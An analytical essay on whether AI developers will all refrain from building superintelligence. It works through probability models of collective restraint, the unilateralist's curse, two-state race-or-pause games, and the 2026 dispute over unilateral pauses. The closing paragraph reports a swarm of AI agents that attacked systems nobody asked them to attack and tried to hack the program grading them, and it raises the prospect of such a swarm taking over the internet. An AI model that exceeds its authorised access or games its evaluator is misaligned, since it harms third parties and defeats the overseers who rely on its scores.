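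A simple version for developers gives them all the same p and makes its value uncertain. Suppose that p comes from a Beta(0.5, 4.5) distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 with a mean of 0.5/(0.5 + 4.5) = 0.1. Half of the draws from it fall below about 0.05, and roughly one in twelve exceeds 0.3. Given p, the developers choose independently. The chance that all refrain is then the average of (1 − p)ⁿ, which works out as

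(4.5/5) × (5.5/6) × (6.5/7) × … × ((n + 3.5)/(n + 4))

| Capable developers | Independent, p = 0.1 | Shared uncertain p, mean 0.1 | Range for any dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.50 to 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0 to 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0 to 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.20 | 0 to 0.90 |

The probability that every developer refrains falls with each added developer in both models, as the proof requires, but it falls much more slowly when reluctance is shared, because each developer that refrains is evidence that p is low. In the shared model, the first factor in the product is 4.5/5, so the first developer refrains with probability 0.90. If five have refrained, the sixth refrains with probability 0.95, and after twenty, the next refrains with probability 0.98. In the independent model, each new developer adds a 10 per cent risk, however many have refrained before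 it.

With twenty developers, an average of two build whether or not their decisions are correlated. The shared p concentrates those builders in fewer scenarios, so when anybody builds at all, an average of 3.4 developers do, compared with 2.3 under independence. Correlation therefore makes restraint fail less often, but more developers build when it does fail, which makes it harder to stop the exceptions one at a time.

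Variation in p can mean two things, with opposite effects. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), Sotos remarks that a spread of chances around a given mean shortens a civilisation's expected survival. That is correct if the spread consists of known, fixed differences between actors, as with the one eager developer. If all the actors instead share one chance whose value is uncertain, the spread raises the probability that nobody acts.

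Even in the shared model, the probability of unanimous restraint eventually approaches zero, roughly in proportion to 1/√n. It would level off above zero only if there were some chance that nobody would build, however many developers there were. Suppose that p is either 0 or 0.2, with equal probability, so that the mean is still 0.1. The probability of restraint is then 0.66 for five developers, 0.55 for ten and 0.51 for twenty, and it never falls below 0.5. For up to ten developers, this two-value model gives similar results to the Beta model, but the two differ greatly when the number is large. Anyone who thinks that disinclination could survive the spread of the technology has to assume something like the two-value model, with a substantial chance that a reason for restraint is strong enough to persuade every capable developer.

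Shared evidence might lead developers to refrain together. If researchers demonstrated convincingly that nobody could control such a system, every developer would become less likely to build it at once. Relying on evidence is risky, though, because an equally public demonstration that control was easy would make them all more likely to build it. Shared norms might also lead developers to refrain, since scientists who train in the same departments and move between the same employers can acquire the same taboos. But He Jiankui's case showed that such a norm can fail to restrain someone.

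A visible accident would work differently, because it happens after an attempt has begun. *Safety Cases* (2024) rejects the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for the risk that at least one of n AI subsystems causes a catastrophe on its own, partly because the people in charge may notice a failed attempt and scrutinize similar systems more closely. Under the strict response it calls "one and done", a catastrophe happens only if an attempt succeeds before anyone catches one. By analogy, if the first company to try for superintelligence had a frightening accident before any attempt succeeded, the others might give up. Developers would still not have refrained unanimously, but the accident might prevent any of them from building superintelligence.

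### Restraint year after year

A single pᵢ for a whole period conceals how long the period is. Let h be the chance that a developer which has refrained so far begins to build in a given year. If the developers and the years are all independent, n developers refrain for T years with probability (1 − h)^(nT). Five developers with a yearly chance of 2 per cent each get through ten years with probability

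0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

Any one of them, considered alone, would get through the decade with probability 0.82.

Only the number of developer-years matters in this formula, so five developers over ten years are equivalent to ten developers over five. Sotos applies the same rule to actors able to end civilisation and derives an approximation in which the median time until the first one acts is 0.7 divided by the product of their number and their yearly chance of acting. For the five developers, the median is about seven years, but the probability that all of them refrain falls to 90 per cent after only about one year.

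Very small chances add up too. In the 2021 paper, Sotos imagines 3,000 molecular biologists who know how to destroy civilisation, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing it. The median time until one of them does is 231 years, and with 30,000 biologists it is 23. If five developers each had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of building superintelligence, the probability that all of them would refrain would be 0.95 over a decade but only 0.22 over three centuries, and Chalmers's original time frame ran to centuries. The risk starts to accumulate when developers become capable, so if that happens sooner than Chalmers expected, restraint has to last longer.

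The number of capable developers may also grow. If there are five in the first year and one more joins each year, ten years contain 95 developer-years instead of 50, and the probability of unanimous restraint drops from 0.36 to 0.15.

A developer's decisions in successive years are not independent, just as different developers' decisions are not. An organisation that has declined to build for nine years probably has settled reasons, and is less likely than a newcomer to start in the tenth. Suppose the yearly chance of building is the same for all five developers, and is equally likely to be 0 or 4 per cent. The mean is still 2 per cent, but the chance that they all refrain for ten years is 0.56. But a change of leadership or a fall in costs could end a long period of restraint. Years in which a developer could not have built superintelligence are no evidence of what it will do once it can.

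### The missing measurements

In some fields, people can estimate the yearly chance in these formulas from records. *The consequences of a lab escape of a potential pandemic pathogen* (2014), an article arguing for a ban on certain influenza experiments, uses a US government report that documented four undetected or unreported infections among laboratory workers over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year. At that rate, the chance of at least one escape from ten laboratories over ten years is 18 per cent. The article also derives a rate of 2.4 per cent from an official risk assessment for a planned facility in Kansas, which raises the chance to 91 per cent. Both rates are defensible, so the result is very uncertain even in a field with records.

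For superintelligence there is no comparable record, and a short one would be weak evidence. Suppose that five developers had been capable of building it for two years and none had done so. Even if each had an independent 26 per cent chance of building it every year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that none of them would in two years.

Barrett and Baum (2016) faced the same lack of data on a larger scale in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. They drew a fault tree, a diagram that joins events with AND and OR to show which combinations lead to a given outcome. One condition for the catastrophe they model is that people create an AI able to improve itself repeatedly. They left out the probabilities because many were highly uncertain and rigorous estimates would have needed much more research. Anyone who offers a single figure for unanimous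 restraint has had to guess each pᵢ and how strongly the developers' choices are correlated.

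## Mistaken judgements and choices that depend on other developers

So far, each developer's chance of building superintelligence has been a guess. That chance depends partly on whether the developer judges, perhaps wrongly, that superintelligence would be good, and partly on what it expects other developers to do. As the number of developers grows, honest mistakes make it less likely that all of them will hold back. Expectations about other developers can have the same effect or the opposite one.

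### When the most optimistic estimate decides

Suppose twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles, and all of them want only what is best for the world. Nineteen decide that the harm would outweigh the benefit, but the twentieth decides the opposite and goes ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use this example in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* to introduce what they call the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning agents can act alone, the outcome depends on the most optimistic agent's estimate, so harmful acts happen too often. One of their real cases is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people there could have done it in the nineteenth century, and in 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin did, saying that a few rabbits would do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas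 of farmland.

In the model, N agents consider an act whose true value, V\*, none of them knows. Each agent's estimate is V\* plus a random error, independent of the others' errors, and the agent acts if its estimate is above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. If V\* is negative, an agent acts by mistake when its error is large enough to outweigh the harm. The probability of that is

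p = 1 − F(−V\*)

and the probability that at least one of the N agents acts is

P = 1 − F(−V\*)ᴺ

If a harmful act has V\* = −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an agent acts only if its error exceeds 1, which has probability 0.16. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 0.5 with four agents and 0.82 with ten.

This is the product rule for independent choices, but here p results from errors in estimating the value, not from greed or recklessness. Each agent is as likely to underestimate the value as to overestimate it, but the group is biased because only the highest estimate counts. The highest estimate exceeds the true value by 1.03 on average among four agents and by 1.87 among twenty, whereas the average of all the estimates gets closer to the truth as the group grows. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because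 the bidder who most overestimates an item's worth tends to win it and pay too much.

The size of the harm matters only relative to the spread of the errors. If V\* were −3 and the errors stayed the same, four agents would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of producing a mistake. If the errors were also three times as large, the chance would return to about a half. So in this model a disaster that everyone can recognise is less likely to be caused by mistake than a moderate harm that is hard to judge. Superintelligence could be both disastrous and hard to judge. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites survey data in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe such as permanent loss of human control, while the rest, about half, thought it less likely.

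### Raising the threshold for acting

A bidder who knows about the winner's curse bids less than the item seems to be worth. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a similar correction for an agent deciding whether to act. The agent's decision to act makes a difference only if all the others have decided against acting, and in that case its own estimate is probably the highest, and therefore probably too high. The agent should ask what the act is worth assuming the others have all declined, which amounts to acting only if its first estimate passes some threshold above zero.

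They calculate the best threshold for a case in which both V\* and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A lone agent should act on any estimate above 0. With two agents, each should act only on an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1. For the harmful act with V\* = −1, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 reduces the chance that at least one of four agents acts from 50 to 9 per cent. If the act were beneficial, with V\* = +1, at least one of them would still carry it out 94 per cent of the time.

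These figures assume that every agent uses the threshold. If three of the four do and the fourth still acts on any estimate above zero, the chance of the harmful act rises from 0.09 to 0.21. A single exception therefore makes the threshold less effective, though it still helps.

Few people can carry out such calculations, and the value of a real project seldom fits on a single scale. The three therefore propose a more general *principle of conformity*. Anyone who could act alone for the common good, or could alone block something, should become reluctant enough to do so that unilateral acts are no longer expected to be too frequent. Agents could pool what they know before deciding, although people often still disagree after thorough discussion. They could also keep their own opinions and let the group decide what happens, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". With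 five agents and V\* = −1, somebody acts 58 per cent of the time if each decides alone, but a majority would vote for the act only about 3 per cent of the time. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest agent decide, brings the risk back down to 16 per cent, because height is unrelated to optimism.

Scientists managed something like this in mid-1974, when American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where attendees agreed on guidelines. But it lasted less than a year, and everyone involved could expect the research to resume.

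One objection is that past mavericks often seem to have been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the US military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so a vote among those people would have stopped him. The paper offers several replies. People may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures. The vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have supported Ellsberg. And if past generations were too deferential for other reasons, the curse may have partly corrected that while still being a bias. The objection is also weaker for irreversible acts. Societies can tolerate mavericks when they survive the mistaken ones, but they might not survive a mistake with superintelligence.

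Deciding who gets a vote is a more awkward problem for superintelligence. Bostrom and colleagues note that some agents are incapable of an act only because they decided long ago that it would be bad and never developed the means. A vote among capable developers would leave out every organisation that considered the project and declined to start, while including those optimistic enough to spend billions on becoming capable. The model's symmetrical errors don't account for this selection, so a 16 per cent chance of error is probably too low for these developers. Bostrom and colleagues also imagine a country that wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. The principle of conformity gives the others some reason to exclude that country from the vote, but no way to stop it from going ahead.

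### Developers that want profit or power

The model assumes that every agent cares only about the common good and that the value of the act does not depend on who performs it. Both assumptions fit AI developers poorly.

We can drop the first assumption by adding a private gain g, so that a developer builds if its estimate of the value to everyone plus g is above zero. With V\* = −1 and g = 1, each developer builds with probability 0.50 instead of 0.16, and the chance that at least one of four builds is 0.94. With a larger g, a developer could build superintelligence while knowing that the world would be worse off. Such a developer hasn't made a mistake, so better information about the harm to others gives it no reason to stop. The principle of conformity doesn't either, because it applies to people who act out of concern for the common good. Evidence of danger could still restrain a selfish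 developer if the danger included losing its own profits, power or life, because g would then be smaller.

The second assumption fails because developers often think superintelligence would be safer in their own hands than in a rival's. Such a developer may believe that if it doesn't build superintelligence, someone worse will. The curse model leaves out this reasoning because it assumes that when an agent holds back, nothing changes unless another agent makes a mistake.

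Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He saw the discovery as a threat to mankind and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out he changed his mind, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and by confiding in colleagues he set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. His willingness had depended on a mistaken judgement about what others were doing.

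### Whether an extra developer makes the others keener

The proof that an extra developer cannot raise the chance of unanimous restraint assumes that the other developers don't change their behaviour. If they do respond to the newcomer, whether they become more or less likely to build superintelligence depends largely on whether a developer gains or loses when another one builds it.

In the volunteer's dilemma, inaction becomes more likely as the number of players grows, because each player wants the thing done but would rather leave it to another. If the burden of acting is half the benefit each player gets when someone acts, the chance that nobody acts rises from 0.25 with two players to 0.46 with ten. Each player's chance of acting falls from 0.50 to 0.07, which more than offsets the larger number of players who might act.

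This is the most favourable case for the idea that a large group of developers will restrain itself, yet restraint is still not secure. However many developers there are, the chance that nobody builds never exceeds the cost of building divided by the benefit, which here is a half. That chance can approach certainty only if the cost is nearly as large as the benefit. The effect also depends on the developers being alike. If everyone expects the keenest developer to build, the others can leave the work to it and it has no reason to wait, so adding more reluctant developers makes no difference.

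In a race for a prize, a developer loses when somebody else builds. Suppose that a firm thinks superintelligence too risky to build for its own sake, but also fears coming second. If the net disadvantage of building is half the loss from coming second, the firm will build when the chance that some rival builds if it doesn't is above 50 per cent. If each rival independently has a 10 per cent chance of building, that chance is 47 per cent with six rivals and 52 per cent with seven. Adding the seventh rival therefore makes the firm willing to build, although its view of superintelligence itself hasn't changed. If the rivals are in the same position and learn of its decision, they become willing too, because each now has a competitor that is certain to build.

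In the Racing to the Precipice model, teams give up safety for speed. Roussel and colleagues summarise its finding that teams skimp more on safety when they know too much about a rival's progress, which makes a catastrophe more likely. So although sharing evidence about whether superintelligence is dangerous reduces the errors behind the unilateralist's curse, sharing evidence about who is ahead can make developers more reckless.

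### Two states that can race or pause

Roussel and colleagues wanted to test the common claim that pausing the development of superintelligence is always against a state's own interest. Their game has two states, because they think computing power and talent are too concentrated for other states to matter at present. The Frontrunner leads the Laggard by a capability gap Δ, which combines factors such as computing power, research progress and national income. Each state chooses once whether to race or pause.

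A state that races and wins causes a catastrophe with probability 0.15, a figure the authors base on surveys of researchers. A state that pauses takes every precaution and causes none. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. A catastrophe costs each state C, whichever of them caused it, and C can be greater than 1. The last variable, σ, stands for technological uncertainty and determines how reliably the more capable state wins. If both states make the same choice, the Frontrunner wins with probability

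1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

and if only one of them races, its odds of winning are multiplied by e^(0.15/σ), or about 4.5 when σ is 0.1.

Four patterns of stable behaviour are possible. In "Safe Harmony" both states pause. In "Preemption" both race, even though each may recognise that this will probably end badly. In "Trust" each does whatever it expects the other to do, so the result depends on diplomacy. In "Subversion" the Frontrunner pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the Laggard races because this is its one chance to overtake.

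Which pattern occurs depends mainly on C. Putting some values into the paper's formulas gives these ranges:

| Situation | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | none | above 8.9 |
| Frontrunner ahead by 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C below 1.4 | none | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |
| Evenly matched, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | none | above 5.9 |
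| Evenly matched, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | none | above 2.2 |

Selfish states pause if both think a catastrophe would be bad enough. It doesn't have to seem as bad when victory is worth less or the outcome is harder to predict. A lead can help or hinder a pause. When one state is ahead, a pause that doesn't depend on trust is possible if C exceeds 3.6, whereas evenly matched states would need C to exceed 8.9. But if C is 3, two evenly matched states could agree to pause and keep to it, while if one is ahead by 0.2, the other races whatever the leader does.

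Subversion is a two-player case of the argument that one willing developer is enough. With a gap of 0.2, the Laggard has a 12 per cent chance of winning if both pause and a 38 per cent chance if it alone races. The Laggard therefore races, even though the Frontrunner is sincerely and rationally reluctant to.

Even in Safe Harmony, one of the two states eventually builds superintelligence, because in the formulas their chances of winning add up to one in every case, including when both pause. "Pausing" in this model means stopping for a time and then building carefully, so the results show that self-interest can favour caution, but not that it can favour never building.

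The authors accept that conditions for a moratorium currently look limited, but argue that governments see C, how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning, as rising. They point to opinion polls, open letters from researchers, new national institutes for AI safety and the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries acknowledged catastrophic risks from advanced AI. These are good evidence that the subject has reached governments, but weaker evidence about C, because a government can sign a declaration about the danger while coming to value winning more. The paper also treats each state as a single decision-maker, and the authors note that a government facing an election every four years may discount a long-term national interest.

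### Adding a third state

Roussel and colleagues did not model more than two states, but they expect that additional players would make a stable pause harder. Their formula for a state that is deciding whether to keep to a pause while everyone else does so extends easily to n evenly matched states. Each would win with probability 1/n if all paused. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a state keeps to the pause only if C is at least

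5.18 × (1 − 1/n) − 1

which is 1.6 for two states, 2.5 for three and 3.7 for ten. A state with many rivals would probably lose even if everyone behaved well, so it gives up less by gambling. If a state puts C at 2, it will keep to a pause with one equal rival and break a pause with two.

The threshold levels off, though, and never goes above 4.2. If every state put C higher than that, being the first to break the pause would not be worthwhile, no matter how many evenly matched states there were. Restraint of this kind could survive the spread of a technology, because every capable developer would have the same reason to hold back. But it still requires every state to believe that a catastrophe would be that bad, since a single state that puts C at 1 would break the pause however high the others put it.

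A third state would also make trust harder. With C at 3 and two evenly matched states, pausing is in each state's interest if it thinks the other is at least 48 per cent likely to pause. If a state with two rivals needs the same confidence that both will pause, and it regards their choices as independent, it has to think each of them is about 69 per cent likely to pause.

A newcomer could have the opposite effect if it changed what the others expected to gain. A third strong state might prevent any winner from dominating the world, which would lower W. If W fell from 1 to 0.7, the threshold for three evenly matched states would be 1.4, slightly below the 1.6 for two states competing for complete dominance. Nobody has shown that a real third power would have this effect. The calculation only shows that the number of developers is not enough to predict whether restraint will become more or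 less likely.

More states also make a treaty harder to conclude. Bostrom and his co-authors point out that the unilateralist's curse applies in reverse when an outcome needs everyone's participation, because the participant with the most pessimistic estimate then decides whether it happens. Their examples include treaties that every signatory must ratify and the veto in the UN Security Council. A single state could therefore prevent a pause by underestimating the agreement's value, as well as end one by overestimating the value of superintelligence.

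### The dispute over stopping first

If developers' choices depend on each other, one firm that stops might lead others to stop. In autumn 2026 a group of writers argued about whether this was likely enough to justify stopping alone. Scott Alexander, who had written the story of Dr Good and Dr Amoral a decade earlier, began the dispute with an essay called *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Alexander defines it as the view that companies that take the danger seriously must stop, their employees must quit, and countries must ban or heavily restrict AI progress, whether or not they expect others to go on racing. The blogger Zvi quotes this definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

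Alexander's first choice, which he calls Plan A, is a global pause. He had complained in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* that opponents hear every proposal for a mutual pause as a proposal to stop alone. He thinks a global pause probably won't happen, and wants to preserve a fallback, Plan C. As Buterin (2026) describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the companies most concerned with safety race to widen their lead. Near the point of real danger, they agree on a pause among themselves and work on making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up. Alexander argues that if the careful companies stopped now, they would lose the lead on which this plan depends.

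Alexander's argument assumes that some careless developers will carry on whatever the careful ones do. If so, a careful developer that stops on its own changes who builds superintelligence but not whether it gets built. In a reply that Pace (2026) quotes at length in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander compares stopping to one country giving up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace rejects the comparison. He imagines drug cartels in Mexico arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arming to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. A government that broke up one of these militias would have no reason to reward the other. Nuclear weapons can protect a country without being used, but the two sides disagree about whether a careful company's superintelligence would protect people from a careless one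 or be just as dangerous.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Plan C because he thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted like that. Developers that want to dominate and developers that want to be careful both conclude that they should accelerate because they are the good ones, and he considers their plans almost the same in practice. If every developer reasons this way, all of them will be willing to build superintelligence. *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he also argued Plan C could create mistrust among the safety-focused laboratories. That would be a serious weakness, because the plan needs those laboratories to trust one another enough to pause near the end. Alexander accepts that they might fail to agree.

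Zvi concedes more to Alexander, agreeing that Plan C would suffer if everyone the call addresses obeyed it. But nobody expects that, and he thinks a few more resignations or a reasonable amount of pressure would probably help both plans by alerting the public. He also rejects outright the excuse that if one person does not do an evil thing, someone else will. This moral objection could be sound even if someone else would do it.

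Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that Alexander attacked only the weakest kind of unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped training more powerful models, and perhaps stopped smaller capability research too. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a common definition, and invites others to adapt that definition. It moves its staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them. If others don't pause in response, it resumes training.

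The last condition limits how much a company loses if it is wrong. A company that was six months ahead, stopped for two months and then resumed would still be about four months ahead. The threat to resume may also help persuade rivals to pause. A competitor that would be content with a mutual pause has a reason to join, since the leader will otherwise start again. If the leader had stopped for good, the competitor could carry on without fearing competition from it.

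The model of Roussel and colleagues gives some support to the idea that one developer's pause can lead others to pause. With a gap of 0.2, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, if the Frontrunner races, the Laggard pauses only if it estimates C at 16.4 or more. If the Frontrunner pauses, an estimate of 3.6 is enough. A Laggard with an estimate between those figures would therefore pause if the Frontrunner did, while one with an estimate below 3.6 would use the pause to try to get ahead. Each state chooses only once, so the model leaves out the Frontrunner's threat to resume racing.

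It may be hard to tell whether the others have followed. A rival might slow down for lack of chips, or announce a pause and continue in secret. Irving observes that companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence that needs game theory to interpret. He uses this to dispute Alexander's assumption that a promise to pause if others do is easier to obtain than an unconditional pause. But it also applies to Irving's own plan, because the company has to decide whether to resume based on similar evidence. In a follow-up, Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, Alexander suggested another form of conditional restraint, in which researchers at rival companies would agree to refuse the same risky work.

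How far a pause spreads also depends on how many others each developer wants to see stop first. When an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, he answered "I think so", according to a transcript by Shapira in *Special Report*. A pause by one competitor would not meet that condition. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes how, when every company waits in this way, they may all agree that slowing down would be safer, but none wants to do it first.

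Suppose each of five firms will stop only after the other four have stopped. All five would accept a mutual pause, but none of them starts one, and if one firm stopped anyway, the other four would continue. Now suppose that one firm will stop unprompted, a second will stop once one firm has, a third once two have, a fourth once three have, and the fifth once all four others have. When the first firm stops, the others follow one after another. But if the fifth firm would keep building regardless of what the others did, four firms stop and the fifth continues.

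## Whether any capable developer is willing

Whether a firm like that fifth one exists is an empirical question. The evidence is what people say, what developers spend, and what developers do when caution means giving something up. Statements are weak evidence because they are easy to make. Spending takes more commitment but is harder to interpret, because the same computers can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Conduct is the best evidence, but there is much less of it.

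### Public opinion and the 2025 Statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until two conditions hold: most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public firmly supports the project. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, alongside the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

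Someone could sign the statement and still be eager to build superintelligence once both conditions are met. The signatories are also asking for a prohibition, which would be unnecessary if they expected every developer to hold back anyway. None of the people Bloomberg names runs a firm that could build superintelligence.

The best-known poll on the question dates from the same month, and a comment under the forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) gives its main findings. In the pollsters' summary, 64 per cent feel that superhuman AI should not be developed until somebody proves it safe, and only 5 per cent support the status quo of "fast, unregulated development". The first position is conditional, like the Statement, so the 64 per cent includes people who would welcome superintelligence with the right proof. Anyone who wants fast development under strict rules falls outside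 the 5 per cent. 80,000 Hours cites a different finding, that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, but a person can hold that view and still want superintelligence eventually.

Even near-unanimous public opposition would be weak evidence about the least reluctant developer, and the chance that all developers refrain cannot exceed the chance that this one does. Suppose developers were a random sample of the public, and only the 5 per cent who favour the status quo would build superintelligence. A group of ten developers would have a 40 per cent chance of including at least one willing to build it, and a group of fourteen would have a better than even chance. Real developers chose to invest in AI, so they are probably much keener than the public.

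### Declared aims and investments

Several firms have named superintelligence as their goal. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and announced that a safe superintelligence would be its only product. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the company was starting to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta named his AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs and in July 2025 promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone.

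The clearest Chinese example is Alibaba. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap to artificial superintelligence at the company's Apsara conference in September 2025. In the last of the roadmap's three stages, AI systems improve themselves and surpass human beings. Alibaba had announced in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI infrastructure over three years, and Wu said in September that the company would add to that sum. People often quote the 380 billion yuan as the roadmap's budget, although Alibaba announced it before the roadmap.

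None of these firms seems disinclined. But their leaders were also speaking to investors and possible recruits, and they use "superintelligence" to mean different things. Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence" is an assistant that helps people pursue their own goals, which could fall well short of AI++. Wu's final stage is much closer to Good's intelligence explosion.

AI companies are raising and spending large sums, but little of the money is tied to superintelligence in particular. Alibaba is spending billions on data centres that mostly serve ordinary cloud customers. The Brussels Times opinion article *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* puts the bonds that the largest data-centre companies have issued in 2026 at more than $350 billion. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in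 November, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Zuckerberg says that the "significant majority" of Meta's computing power goes to products that meet users' immediate needs, according to Thomas (2026), in *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*. If so, most of Meta's spending is evidence only that it wants to sell AI. But the spending also makes a later decision to pursue superintelligence cheaper, because a company that owns data centres can switch them from serving customers to training.

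### Willingness to build the next model

A developer can sincerely not want superintelligence and still take each step towards it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes close to this position in two essays. The second, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are the benefits of AI, the danger that authoritarian states will build it first and his belief that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

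Amodei comes much closer to a refusal in the same essay when he discusses "full" recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, that successor builds the next, and no human intervenes or understands what is happening. This is Chalmers's step from AI+ to AI++ without human involvement. Amodei says that AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to let it (quoted at length in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). But he also describes self-improvement as a spectrum, and every AI company is already on it, since companies have used models for years to filter data and speed up calculations.

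Anthropic has moved some way along that spectrum. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WSOC-TV, METR estimated that the company is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI is responsible for much of the speedup. This could have happened without anyone at the company feeling, in any one month, that they were deciding to build superintelligence.

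The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz draws a harsher conclusion in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), writing that Amodei admits Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can lead a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices. This is an overstatement, because Amodei concedes only that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence and also accelerates the field. He denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Still, Mowshowitz's description of what Anthropic does seems accurate, because a company that must stay near the frontier has to move as fast as the leading developers.

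How much willingness the reply needs depends on how superintelligence would come about. If ordinary product improvements could lead to it, as Vinge expected, a developer only has to be willing to build the next model, and every large AI company has shown that it is. If somebody would first have to decide to let the self-improvement loop run unattended, there is less evidence of willingness. That evidence consists mainly of declarations like Wu's, and no firm has yet had to make the decision.

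### Offers to slow down together

In 2026 the companies' leaders began to say that they would slow down if others did. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, recalls that Anthropic's first pledge, in June, applied only if every rival also slowed down. The blogger called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one of the rivals never will. That is a fair criticism of the pledge as a promise, but it is too dismissive of the pledge as evidence of what Anthropic wants, because a firm that sincerely wanted a joint slowdown and feared being the only one to stop would make the same offer.

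A month later, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warn that progress could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

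Mowshowitz also reproduces a count by Andrew Trask of the signatories at three firms:

| Firm | Share who signed | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google / DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

These shares are low, but the denominators presumably include many people who don't work on research, and Mowshowitz says that far more than 4 per cent of the best-known people signed. Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao all signed. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. Mowshowitz thought Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously absent.

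Some of the people who signed the letter therefore also direct the work. Any reluctance the letter expresses had not stopped them from building because, as they explain in it, they expect their competitors to carry on. An optimist can take this as a sign that a credible agreement would change what these firms do, but it also means that without one, their concern has little effect on the chance that they build.

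In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), for two reasons. First, AI was advancing much faster than before, chiefly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack into the program grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

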